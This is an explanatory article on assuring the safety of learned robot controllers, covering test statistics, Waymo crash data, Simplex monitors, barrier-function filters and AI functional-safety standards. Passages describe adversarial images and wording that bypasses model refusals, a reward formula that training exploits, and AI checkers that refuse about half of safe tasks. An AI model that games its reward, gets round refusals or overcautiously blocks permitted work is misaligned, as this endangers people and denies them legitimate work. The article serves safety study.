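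Suppose a household robot does 20 chores a day and succeeds at 80 per cent of them. If one failure in a hundred endangers someone, there is a dangerous failure every 25 days on average. Raising the success rate to 98 per cent cuts failures from four a day to one every two and a half days. But if most of the failures the developer eliminated were harmless, and one in ten of those that remain is dangerous, there is still a dangerous failure every 25 days.

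Some failures are dangerous in themselves. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), turning off the stove was among the single-step training tasks that the model performed worst on. The model also sometimes tried to light the wrong burner when searing meat.

Unusually, HomeLoop also counts actions the robot must not take. Gemma took none of these in the main run, but it did in 15 episodes in the other homes. In seven of the eight homes where researchers tried the task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. This is more likely to spoil a meal than to injure someone, but it shows that a controller that avoids prohibited actions in one home may still take them in another.

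People who judge robots by eye may favor riskier behavior. Atreya and colleagues found that evaluators often gave two policies the same score for progress but preferred one because it moved more swiftly or confidently, and a faster arm hits harder. Before other laboratories could test a new policy, the team had a specially trained person watch it in several scenes, ready to intervene.

### Simulators, scores and updates

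A policy trained in simulation learns the simulator's physics, including its errors. Friction and contact are particularly hard to model. The humanoid in the earlier braking example tips over its toes if it slows by more than 1.6 metres per second squared. On an oily floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, its feet slip at about 1 metre per second squared, so a stop that is safe on dry concrete can make it fall. If the simulated floors were never that slippery, the policy has not been trained to stop on such a floor.

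Agility Robotics also runs Digit's controller in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and NVIDIA writes that differences in contact physics between the simulators expose unusual cases. This is a sensible check, but both simulators can make the same simplification and so miss the same problem.

The scoring formula can also differ from what its author meant. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for each crate it moves and loses 20 for hitting someone. A shortcut past a packing table lets it move 30 more crates an hour but causes one collision an hour. The shortcut gains a net ten points an hour, so training favours it. If the simulated warehouse has no people, the penalty never applies. A much larger penalty would help, but could produce a robot that stands still whenever anyone is in sight.

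Another common score rewards a robot for matching a person's movements. A controller can match a kick perfectly without any information about who is in the way. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a G1 imitating a person's movements in real time kicked and hurt an engineer. An accurate copy of a kick would have hurt the engineer just as much as this one, which the entry describes as incorrect.

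A certificate for a learned controller may not hold after the controller is updated. When programmers change a few lines of ordinary code, they can work out which functions the change affects and retest those. Further training can change every parameter in a network, so a network that gets better at loading dishwashers may get worse at releasing pans, and its earlier test results may no longer apply.

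Developers also often make large changes to learned controllers. Over four releases of GR00T N1, NVIDIA replaced the underlying vision-language model, switched from absolute to relative motions and lengthened the action chunks from 16 steps to 40. Kadam and Parsa note that only the first release has a paper, so outsiders can't check the data and tests behind the others to the same standard.

The same network can behave differently under different settings. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on both failed and good attempts, labeled for speed, quality and mistakes. When they run the model, they set the labels to request fast, high-quality work without mistakes. This makes good use of poor data, but a certificate for such a model would have to cover the settings too, since a request for lower quality would presumably produce clumsier motions.

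### Images that someone has tampered with

An attacker can make a network respond wrongly by changing a camera image too slightly for a person to notice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If a network just added them up with different weights, random noise would mostly cancel out, and its total effect would grow with the square root of 150,000, or about 390. An attacker who knows the weights can push every number in the harmful direction, so that all 150,000 effects add up and the total is nearly 400 times that of equally faint random noise.

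Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why random testing rarely finds such images. An attacker also has to put the disturbance in front of the camera, such as on a printed pattern, and make it work from several angles. Access to the model makes it easier to calculate the disturbance, and developers have published the parameters of several widely used robot models. Attackers can also word instructions to bypass a model's refusals.

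Deliberate attacks weaken the case for certifying a learned controller by its measured failure rate. A robot might misread one scene in a million in ordinary use and still fail every time someone shows it a poster designed to fool its vision system. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity and software robustness.

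### The thrashing robot

In May 2025, a video spread online of a humanoid thrashing its arms and legs while hanging from a frame near two men. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that the men dodged the blows, one of them repositioned the frame and switched the robot off, and nobody was injured. The robot looks like Unitree's H1, which is 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kg. The H1's strongest joints produce 360 newton metres of torque, enough to push with 720 newtons half a metre from the joint. That is about five times the limit for a sustained squeeze on the chest.

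The cause isn't known. The most popular explanation is that the robot was hanging by its head, so its balance controller detected a fall and made increasingly violent corrections that could not work. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents this as the conclusion of investigators but names none. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* attributes it to a YouTube channel, adds that the men may have run a program that misfired, and reports no confirmation from Unitree. heise online considers a coding error likely. According to TechSpot, the video is undated and Unitree had not commented on its authenticity or the cause.

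In a similar video from July 2025, a humanoid thrashes in a harness until its crane falls over. Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK, who posted the video, wrote that the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Futurism identifies the robot as a G1 and says the clip may have been a publicity stunt. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, calls it an H1 and notes that nobody had independently verified the video.

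Liv's explanation is plausible, because a policy trained only with the robot's feet on the floor has never encountered steps that meet no resistance. If the explanation is right, no part was broken, and testing the robot on the ground would not have revealed the problem. A programmer could still have prevented the accident with one hand-written rule that keeps the policy switched off until sensors in the feet detect the robot's weight.

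## How much testing would show that a robot is safe

If engineers can't predict what a robot will do by examining its neural network, they can still run the robot for a long time and count how often it endangers someone. The rarer the danger they want to rule out, the longer they have to run the robot.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has dangerous events at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it works for T hours without one is e^(−λT). After a clean record, a tester wants to know the highest rate that is still plausible. By the usual convention, a rate is too high to be plausible if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is where

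e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If a robot has run for 3,000 hours without a dangerous event, we can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of such events is below one per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that.

Performance level d, the usual grade for a robot's safety functions, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or about four months for a thousand robots. One failure during testing would raise the total to 4.7 million hours, and a second would raise it to 6.3 million.

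The rule also applies to trials. The G1's 12 clean stops in the Siemens cell rule out only failure rates above about 22 per cent. Showing that it meets the PL d figure of one fall in 42,000 stops would take about 126,000 clean stops, or three months of continuous testing at one stop a minute.

Agility's Digit has one of the longest published records of any humanoid. Claims Journal reports more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still used that figure in November. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous events is 3/65,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. At that rate, 500 robots working eight hours a day would have a dangerous event about every five days. Digit may be much safer than this, but 65,000 hours are too few to tell.

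The calculation also assumes that the hours are independent. The operator, GXO, says Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia. If it walked only on a dry floor, moving another 100,000 totes would add almost no evidence about how safely it walks on a wet one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) therefore lets the assessor account for doubts about whether success in one run makes success in the next more likely.

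### A failed safeguard is not an injury

PL d's limit of one per million hours applies to dangerous failures of a safety function, though people sometimes misread it as a limit on injuries. Injuries can be rarer, since most such failures hurt nobody, or more common, since a robot can do something dangerous while its safety functions work. A household robot whose person detector never fails might still put a metal bowl in the microwave once every 10,000 hours, which is a hundred times as often as PL d allows the detector to fail dangerously.

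The evidence for the two rates also differs. Automation World reports a PL d rating for Digit's onboard controller. Digit's 65,000 hours neither confirm nor contradict that rating, because such ratings come from the failure rates of parts. A relay maker can measure those rates by testing thousands of identical relays at once, but the developer of a learned policy can't establish its failure rate this way.

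A robot with a broken safeguard can also have a clean injury record, because a person detector that has failed does no harm until someone gets in the robot's way. Engineers have to trigger a safety function deliberately and repeatedly to learn whether it works.

### What 271 million driverless miles can show

Self-driving cars have by far the best field record of any machine with a learned controller. In 2016, when these cars had driven very little, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far they would have to drive to show that they were safe. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

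That is the easiest version of the question. The table gives their estimates for harder ones, all at 95 per cent confidence.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than human drivers' (if it has none at all) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is 20 per cent lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

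Kalra and Paddock, at RAND, asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them, and estimated that driving the required 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Jones (2025) calls that figure "silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but those cars would already be on public roads, so the bigger fleet doesn't help a company prove safety before release.

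Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 3 and 58. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

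The result depends on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. Waymo uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 75 per cent. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with human crashes per mile would make their relative crash rate look nearly twice as high as it is.

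The comparison with human drivers also depends on the city. Waymo's injury rate is 90 per cent lower than theirs in San Francisco but only 65 per cent lower in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, and the difference is mostly due to the human rate, which is 2.7 times as high in San Francisco.

Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions with fewer miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a safety institute that American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, explains that the researchers had to decide from written descriptions which of Waymo's crashes a reasonable person would have reported.

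The comparison leaves out several things a passenger or a regulator might want to know:

- It covers surface streets only, so it is no evidence about the freeways from which California barred Waymo in November.
- It makes no adjustment for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo's cities get little snow.
- The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo knows of no public data that would allow a comparison with taxi drivers.
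- It combines all of Waymo's software releases.

An average can also hide a weak spot. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that overall rates miss such concentrations of risk, and also miss shifts of risk from one group of people to another. There is no sign that Waymo's cars shifted risk to pedestrians, whose injury crashes fell by 93 per cent.

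The mileage so far is too small to judge the rate of fatal crashes. At RAND's national rate, there would be about three deaths on average in 271.3 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths about 5 per cent of the time and at most one about 20 per cent of the time. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city streets. Waymo considers its own mileage too small and doesn't report deaths separately. Estimates of the mileage needed vary with the size of the improvement to be shown. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles from Volvo for a 50 per cent improvement and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9 per cent. It criticises both estimates, along with RAND's, for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

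### Why robots have no comparable record

Household robots could accumulate operating hours quickly, but interpreting those hours is harder. Ten thousand robots working four hours a day would reach 3 million hours in 75 days.

There is no ready figure for how often people hurt someone per hour of housework, and an average across tasks would mislead anyway. If people caused an injury once in 10,000 hours of cooking and once in 100,000 hours of folding laundry, a laundry-folding robot that injured someone every 50,000 hours would look five times as safe as a human cook but be twice as dangerous as a person folding laundry. A fair baseline would also have to separate injuries to the worker from injuries to others. People who cook mostly burn themselves, and a robot cook removes that risk but may create a new one for a toddler nearby.

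Spreading test hours over many tasks weakens the evidence for each one. If a robot fleet runs for 3 million hours without a dangerous event, divided equally among 200 tasks, each task gets 15,000 hours, and the upper limit on the rate of dangerous events for each task is one in 5,000 hours.

Gaps in reporting also make safety hard to measure. American regulators require the operators of driverless cars to report even minor crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage, but IIHS researchers still found the federal system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). For robots, the federal workplace reports and the Ohio compensation claims count injuries but not the hours robots worked. The AI Incident Database, which lists the kick in Urumqi, draws heavily on news reports,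 which can't be used to calculate an injury rate. A useful system would record the hours of use, the task and the software version along with each injury.

Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that sells data services for AI, thinks humanoids are about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems needed to learn from failures in the field. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) reports this view and adds that a polished demonstration reveals nothing about rare, messy situations. Cass has a commercial interest, but the second point follows from the rule of three, because T is very small in a demonstration.

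### Getting by with fewer hours

Developers can use simulation to test rare or dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are good evidence about crashes that people cause, but reconstructing such crashes can't reveal those that only software would cause, such as Uber's in Tempe. For household robots, errors in simulating friction and contact make the results less certain.

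Testers can also stage dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use, then adjust the result for how rare they are. Suppose a toddler runs up to a robot that is carrying a hot pan once in 10,000 hours of use. If the developer stages 3,000 such encounters with a child-sized dummy and no burn results, the chance of a burn per encounter is at most one in 1,000. At one encounter per 10,000 hours, that means at most one burn from this cause in 10 million hours. Waiting for 3,000 real encounters would take 30 million hours. But if toddlers actually run up ten times as often, the limit is ten times too low. The method also covers only situations that someone thought of.

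Near misses are far more common than injuries, so they can give warning earlier. Waymo's eleven entries into closed freeway lanes hurt nobody, so a regulator who counted only injuries would have had no reason to act. Estimating an injury rate from near misses is much harder. A robot that reliably stops 5 cm from people may log hundreds of near misses without touching anybody, while a robot that fails to detect a child logs none.

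A company can release its robots in stages, so that few people are exposed while the evidence is thin. *Confidence bootstrapping*, a method for self-driving cars that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes, ties each stage to a cautious prediction of how likely the next stretch of driving is to be free of failures. In a simpler version, an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. After T clean hours, the chance of another t clean hours is then

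T / (T + t)

After 65,000 hours without an incident, this calculation gives a 91 per cent chance of another 6,500 and a 50 per cent chance of another 65,000, but only a 2 per cent chance of another 3 million. The sensible course is therefore to expand deployment a little at a time. Agility's business chief, Daniel Diez, describes something similar when he says that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". But each stage also changes the conditions, and hours among trained warehouse staff are poor evidence of how safe a robot would be around toddlers.

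### Starting with some confidence

RAND's calculation uses mileage as the only evidence. In a message that Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City St George's in London, says this is unrealistic because nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first. Strigini and his colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with the confidence the assessor can justify before testing and assumes the worst about everything else.

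The effect on the hours can be large. Suppose the assessor is confident to some degree, θ, that a robot has at most one dangerous event in 100 million hours, and wants to be 95 per cent sure that it has at most one in a million. The worst case is that a robot failing the first test only just fails the second too. After T clean hours, the odds in the robot's favour are then at least

θ/(1 − θ) × e^((10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁸)T)

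and they have to reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence before testing (θ) | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 94% | 195,000 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high initial confidence could make the amount of testing feasible. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to cars that have had a few failures. But most of the reduction in testing comes from θ, the initial confidence, which has to be justified. An assessor who is already 94 per cent sure hardly needs the test. Known parts and a readable circuit could justify that confidence in a gate switch, but it is hard to see what would support 90 per cent confidence that a learned policy has a failure rate of one in 100 million hours. Strigini and Bev Littlewood made this objection in 1993 about airliners. Companies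 claimed fewer than one accident in a billion hours, but the flights before certification added almost no evidence for that claim.

### Whether old hours count after an update

Robot software changes often. If a developer updates a policy every 30 days and each robot works eight hours a day, the developer needs 12,500 robots to collect 3 million hours on one version. Developers would therefore like to count hours from earlier versions too.

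If the old version had at most one dangerous event in a million hours, and the update can't have made the robot more dangerous, the new version meets the same limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* cites methods of this kind for self-driving cars. These methods can strengthen the case that a new version is safe when it has driven few miles.

The argument depends on the second premise. That premise is believable for an update that only lowers the top speed of an arm on a heavy wheeled base. It is less believable for the same change in a humanoid, which may swing its arms to keep its balance. It is hardest to defend after retraining, which can make a policy worse at tasks the developer never meant to change.

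Small doubts also add up. In the worst case, an assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the old version is safe, and 95 per cent sure that an update did no harm, can be only 90 per cent sure that the new version is safe. After ten such updates, the worst-case confidence falls to 45 per cent.

Waymo pools the miles from its releases because each release alone would have too few. This means a bad release could go unnoticed for some time. Over 5 million miles, an average release would have three or four injury crashes, and one that was twice as dangerous would have about seven. But an average release would also have seven or more about one time in 20. Waymo relies on separate checks before each release to catch such problems.

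The argument also fails if the surroundings change. Agility can reuse what it learned about lifting totes behind barriers, but it has to start a new count for Digit 5's work beside people, especially because the new model also has redesigned legs.

A developer could avoid restarting the whole count by putting the most important safety decisions in a small, separate component that stays the same when the policy changes. Tests of that component would remain valid for longer, unless the new policy puts it in situations the old one never did.

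## Monitors and filters around a learned controller

A monitor or filter sits between the learned policy and the motors, checks every command, and blocks or changes the dangerous ones. The policy can be arbitrarily complex because engineers only have to verify the layer around it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach as a practical complement to testing while complete verification of learned systems is not yet possible.

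### Switching to a backup controller

The classic design is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: a high-performance controller that nobody may have fully verified, a backup controller, a monitor and a switch. On a humanoid crossing a warehouse, they might work like this:

1. The learned policy proposes a command, such as walking on at one metre per second.
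2. The backup controller computes its own command, such as slowing to a stand.
3. The monitor calculates where the policy's command would take the robot in the next time step, and whether the backup could still stop it safely from there.
4. If so, the switch sends the policy's command to the motors. Otherwise it sends the backup's.

The monitor has to act before the robot is in danger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. Suppose the robot needs 62 cm to stop, like the G1 in the Siemens cell, and has to stay 50 cm from a person who is standing still. Its state becomes unrecoverable at 1.12 metres from the person. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can cover another 10 cm between checks, so the monitor has to switch to the backup at 1.22 metres.

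*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that calculates every position a car could soon reach. A backup controller takes over if any of those positions overlap an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

The backup is the weak part of this design for a humanoid because it has to keep the robot balanced, whereas a wheeled robot's backup can be little more than a brake. The controller that keeps a walking robot balanced is often a neural network too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that a backup need not be proven safe in advance if a computer checks its plans as the machine runs. The computer works out a complete backup manoeuvre before it accepts each new command. If a check fails, the machine carries out the last manoeuvre that passed.

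Mehmood and colleagues proved that this works even if both controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands, and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft with neural network controllers. But the check has to predict the machine's motion correctly, and the motion of an aircraft in open air is easier to predict than that of a foot on a wet floor.

A robot also has to get back to work after its backup controller takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design the backup keeps control forever. Under that design, a warehouse robot that stopped when someone walked past would never resume work. The paper's version returns control to the neural network and retrains it to make fewer unsafe choices. Retraining would undermine a certificate for the network itself, but here the safety argument doesn't rely on the network.

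### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter correct a command without replacing it. In Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025), Andrew Singletary compares the function to an invisible wall. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which sells such filters.

An engineer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

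dh/dt ≥ −a h

where a is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the robot uses the whole allowance, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−at) and never reaches zero.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away from a person who is standing 1.5 metres in front of it. If h is the distance between them minus 0.5 metres, it is now 1 metre and falls at the robot's approach speed v. With a = 1 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −1, so the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, and to 0.1 metres per second at 0.6 metres.

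The filter makes the smallest change that meets the condition. If the policy commands 1.5 metres per second towards the person and 0.4 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 1 and leaves the sideways motion alone. In general, the computer looks for the command u that minimises

|u − u_policy|²

while satisfying one such condition for each person, obstacle or pair of limbs. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve in real time. The filter needs to consider only the robot's current state, so it avoids the impossible task of checking every posture in advance.

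The constant a has to suit how hard the robot can brake. A robot that follows the cap slows down at a × v, which is 1 metre per second squared in the example. With a = 2, it could approach at 2 metres per second from the same distance, but would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared. The humanoid in the earlier braking example tips over its toes when it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. Even a = 1 leaves it no braking margin on an oily floor, where its feet slip at about 1 metre per second squared.

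### Working backwards from a collision

Distance alone doesn't show whether a moving robot can still stop, so a good h is often hard to choose. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates one. The method starts with the failure set, such as all states in which the robot is too close to a person, and works backwards to find every state from which no control input can prevent failure.

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, gives a version for a robot that moves in time steps:

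V(s) = min{ h(s), max V(s′) }

Here s is the robot's state, s′ is its state after the next command, and the maximum is over all available commands. V is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it always chooses the best command. It equals the robot's current margin or the highest V it can reach with its next command, whichever is smaller. The continuous version also assumes the worst disturbances within a stated limit, such as shoves up to a certain force.

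Suppose a robot in a narrow corridor is moving towards a person who is standing still 1.5 metres away, and it must stay at least 0.5 metres from them. If it can brake at 1 metre per second squared, it needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. At 1 metre per second, it can stop 1 metre from the person, so V is 0.5 metres. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 1.125 metres and ends up 0.375 metres from the person, so V is −0.125 metres. In the second case, the robot isn't too close yet, but no command can prevent it from getting too close.

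Computers usually solve the equation on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 values per variable, a grid for position and speed in a corridor has 10,000 points. Six variables need 10¹² points, which would take 4 terabytes of memory at four bytes each. The 29-joint G1 has 35 variables for its position and posture and another 35 for their speeds, which would need 10¹⁴⁰ points. Grid methods are therefore practical for only a handful of variables.

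One way around this is to use a reduced model, such as a disc that slides across the floor. The disc has few variables, but an elbow that sticks out beyond it can hit someone while V is still positive. A wider disc covers the elbow but may not fit down an aisle. The robot also won't follow the disc's motion exactly. Li cites FaSTrack, which calculates a limit on how far the robot can deviate from that motion. An engineer can add this limit to the safety distance.

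Another way is to train a neural network to estimate V. The network can handle many variables and even camera images, but its estimate may be wrong in situations that were rare in training, so the mathematical guarantee no longer holds.

### Two tests on humanoids

Li used both shortcuts in a filter for the G1. The filter changes only three commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning), and Unitree's controller moves the joints. One neural network estimates how safe the proposed command is. If the estimate is too low, the robot instead follows a command from a second network, which was trained to choose the safest command. This resembles Simplex, except that both the monitor and the backup are learned.

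In ten arrangements, Li placed a blue bin close to the straight path between the robot and its goal. Each filter used a camera, a lidar (a laser distance sensor) or both. Li tested the filters after training in simulation and again after further training on 157 recorded walks by the real robot.

| Sensors | Collisions in 10 runs, simulation training only | Collisions in 10 runs, after real-world training |
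|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 10 |
| Camera | 8 | 5 |
| Lidar | 3 | 1 |
| Camera and lidar | 2 | 1 |

With both sensors and the extra training, the robot reached its goal without a collision in eight of the ten runs. This is a large improvement, but one collision in ten runs is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 39 per cent. Li trained the filter to keep the robot a metre from obstacles, but its closest approach to the centre of the bin averaged 68 cm. The robot also averaged only about 0.26 metres per second, and a stationary bin is much easier to avoid than a moving toddler.

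*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a barrier filter on a remotely operated humanoid. When the operator moved the robot's right hand towards an obstacle, the filter changed the motion, and there was no collision in any of three trials. But the paper also reports that the barrier function h fell below zero in all three, which means the safety constraint was violated, and that the computer's models of the hand and the obstacle overlapped by up to 8 cm.

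Overlapping models don't necessarily mean contact, because engineers often make the models larger than the real parts. But h should never have fallen below zero. The paper concludes that the filter can ensure safety if engineers choose one of its settings well. Engineers would still be wise to add several centimetres to the safety distance, because the proof applies only to a model of the robot.

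### What a filter needs in order to work

A filter can't protect someone whom the robot's sensors miss. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) compares several filters by where they get their obstacle data. One system for the G1 gets it from an Apple Vision Pro headset, and another must be given the shape of the surroundings in advance. The paper's own system uses a camera on the robot, which is harder but closer to what a household robot would need.

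Singletary's example of a successful filter is software from 3Laws that prevented pilots of the X-62A test aircraft from exceeding limits on area, altitude and G-force. An aircraft's instruments measure these quantities directly, but a household robot has to infer its distance to the nearest toddler from images or laser points.

Sensors also have blind spots and delays. The lidar on Li's robot covers angles from 7 degrees above the horizontal to 52 degrees below it. If the lidar is 1.2 metres above the floor, it cannot see a crawling baby 30 cm high within about 70 cm, although a camera that points downwards may help. The lidar updates about seven times a second, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 23 cm between updates. The filter for groups of moving robots in *Can I join you?* (2026) treats a remotely driven robot as stationary between updates, so the paper calls the filter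 a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions.

Filters that prevent contact also need exceptions, because a robot has to touch whatever it picks up. The electrical-switching system exempts the object its operator selects. A care robot would have to exempt the person it is lifting, who would then need some other protection, such as a limit on force.

Even with perfect information, the robot may have no safe command left. In the barrier example, if the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second, which it can't do with a wall behind it.

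Now suppose two people approach the robot from opposite sides in a corridor, each at one metre per second and 1.2 metres away. The filter requires the robot to move away from each of them at 0.3 metres per second, which is impossible. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot should do in such cases. Standing still is probably best, since people can usually avoid a robot that isn't moving.

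### Hot soup and sharp knives

A barrier function can express only constraints that an engineer can write in terms of quantities the robot can measure or estimate. A limit based only on the distance between a robot's hand and a child is the same whether the hand holds a bowl of hot soup or cold cereal. A filter that treats a knife as a simple obstacle shape may not distinguish between offering it handle first and blade first.

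One response is to translate such hazards into geometry. If a bowl is 16 cm wide and the soup is 2 cm below the rim, the soup spills when the bowl tilts by about 14 degrees. An engineer can set h to 14 degrees minus the tilt, with some allowance for sloshing. Another rule could keep a knife's blade pointing away from the nearest person. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* cites work by Selvaggio and colleagues, who used barrier functions and a map prepared beforehand to enforce semantic rules on a robot arm. But the filter still depends on something, usually another learned model, to identify the soup and the knife. If that model labels the soup as cereal, the filter will enforce the wrong rule.

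Another proposal is to have a second AI model check the first one's plans against written rules. The EmbodiSafety results suggest such a checker would be overcautious, because even the best model held back on about half of the image tasks it could have done safely. At that rate, if a household robot did 20 chores a day, the checker would wrongly interrupt about ten of them.

A checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 1,000 tasks and the checker misses 5 per cent of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in 20,000 tasks. If both models misunderstand the same situations, perhaps because they were trained on similar data, the rate could still be close to one in 1,000. EmbodiSafety tested models one at a time, so its results don't show whether a planner and a checker would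 make the same mistakes.

### When AI is the safety function

A light curtain stops a machine when anything breaks its beams, so it doesn't have to recognise people. A robot that works among boxes and trolleys has to tell people from objects, or it would stop for every box. If a neural network detects people and triggers the stop, the network is part of the safety function, and engineers can no longer leave it uncertified.

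The main guidance on this is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report classifies AI partly by its role, which it calls the usage level. The table gives examples for a humanoid.

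| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety function | A network detects a person and triggers a stop |
| A2 | Supports the safety system without making its decisions | A network reports that a camera is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool generates test scenes |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it | A task policy often makes the robot stop |
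| D | Is outside the safety function and can't affect it | A speech model runs on a separate computer |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Those standards cover only part of what Class II needs, but additional methods can fill the gap. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. According to the report, deep neural networks are likely to be in Class II or III. It offers no acceptable way to use Class III technology at levels A to C, but any class is acceptable at level D.

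A verified layer can move a robot's task policy to level C or D, but a person detector stays at A1. By the same logic, a learned balance controller that has to carry out the stop also stays at A1. At levels A to C, the scheme allows only networks that finish learning before use, so a detector that kept learning during use would not qualify.

A person detector needs strong test evidence to qualify as Class II, and the report says the target failure rate should determine the size of the test database. By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than one person in 100,000 takes 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. Ten seconds of video of someone in a dark coat, at 30 frames per second, provides 300 images but little more than one independent encounter.

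Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, summarise the report's three designs for safer systems: backup, supervision and redundancy. Simplex is an example of backup, and a barrier filter is one of supervision. According to the report, simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it merely imitates the limiter, which defeats the purpose of using it.

Redundancy means using several detectors. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. If one miss in 50 is shared, they both miss one person in 50,000. The technical report *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to shared faults in learned components, and therefore suggests using different teams, training data and sensors for each component.

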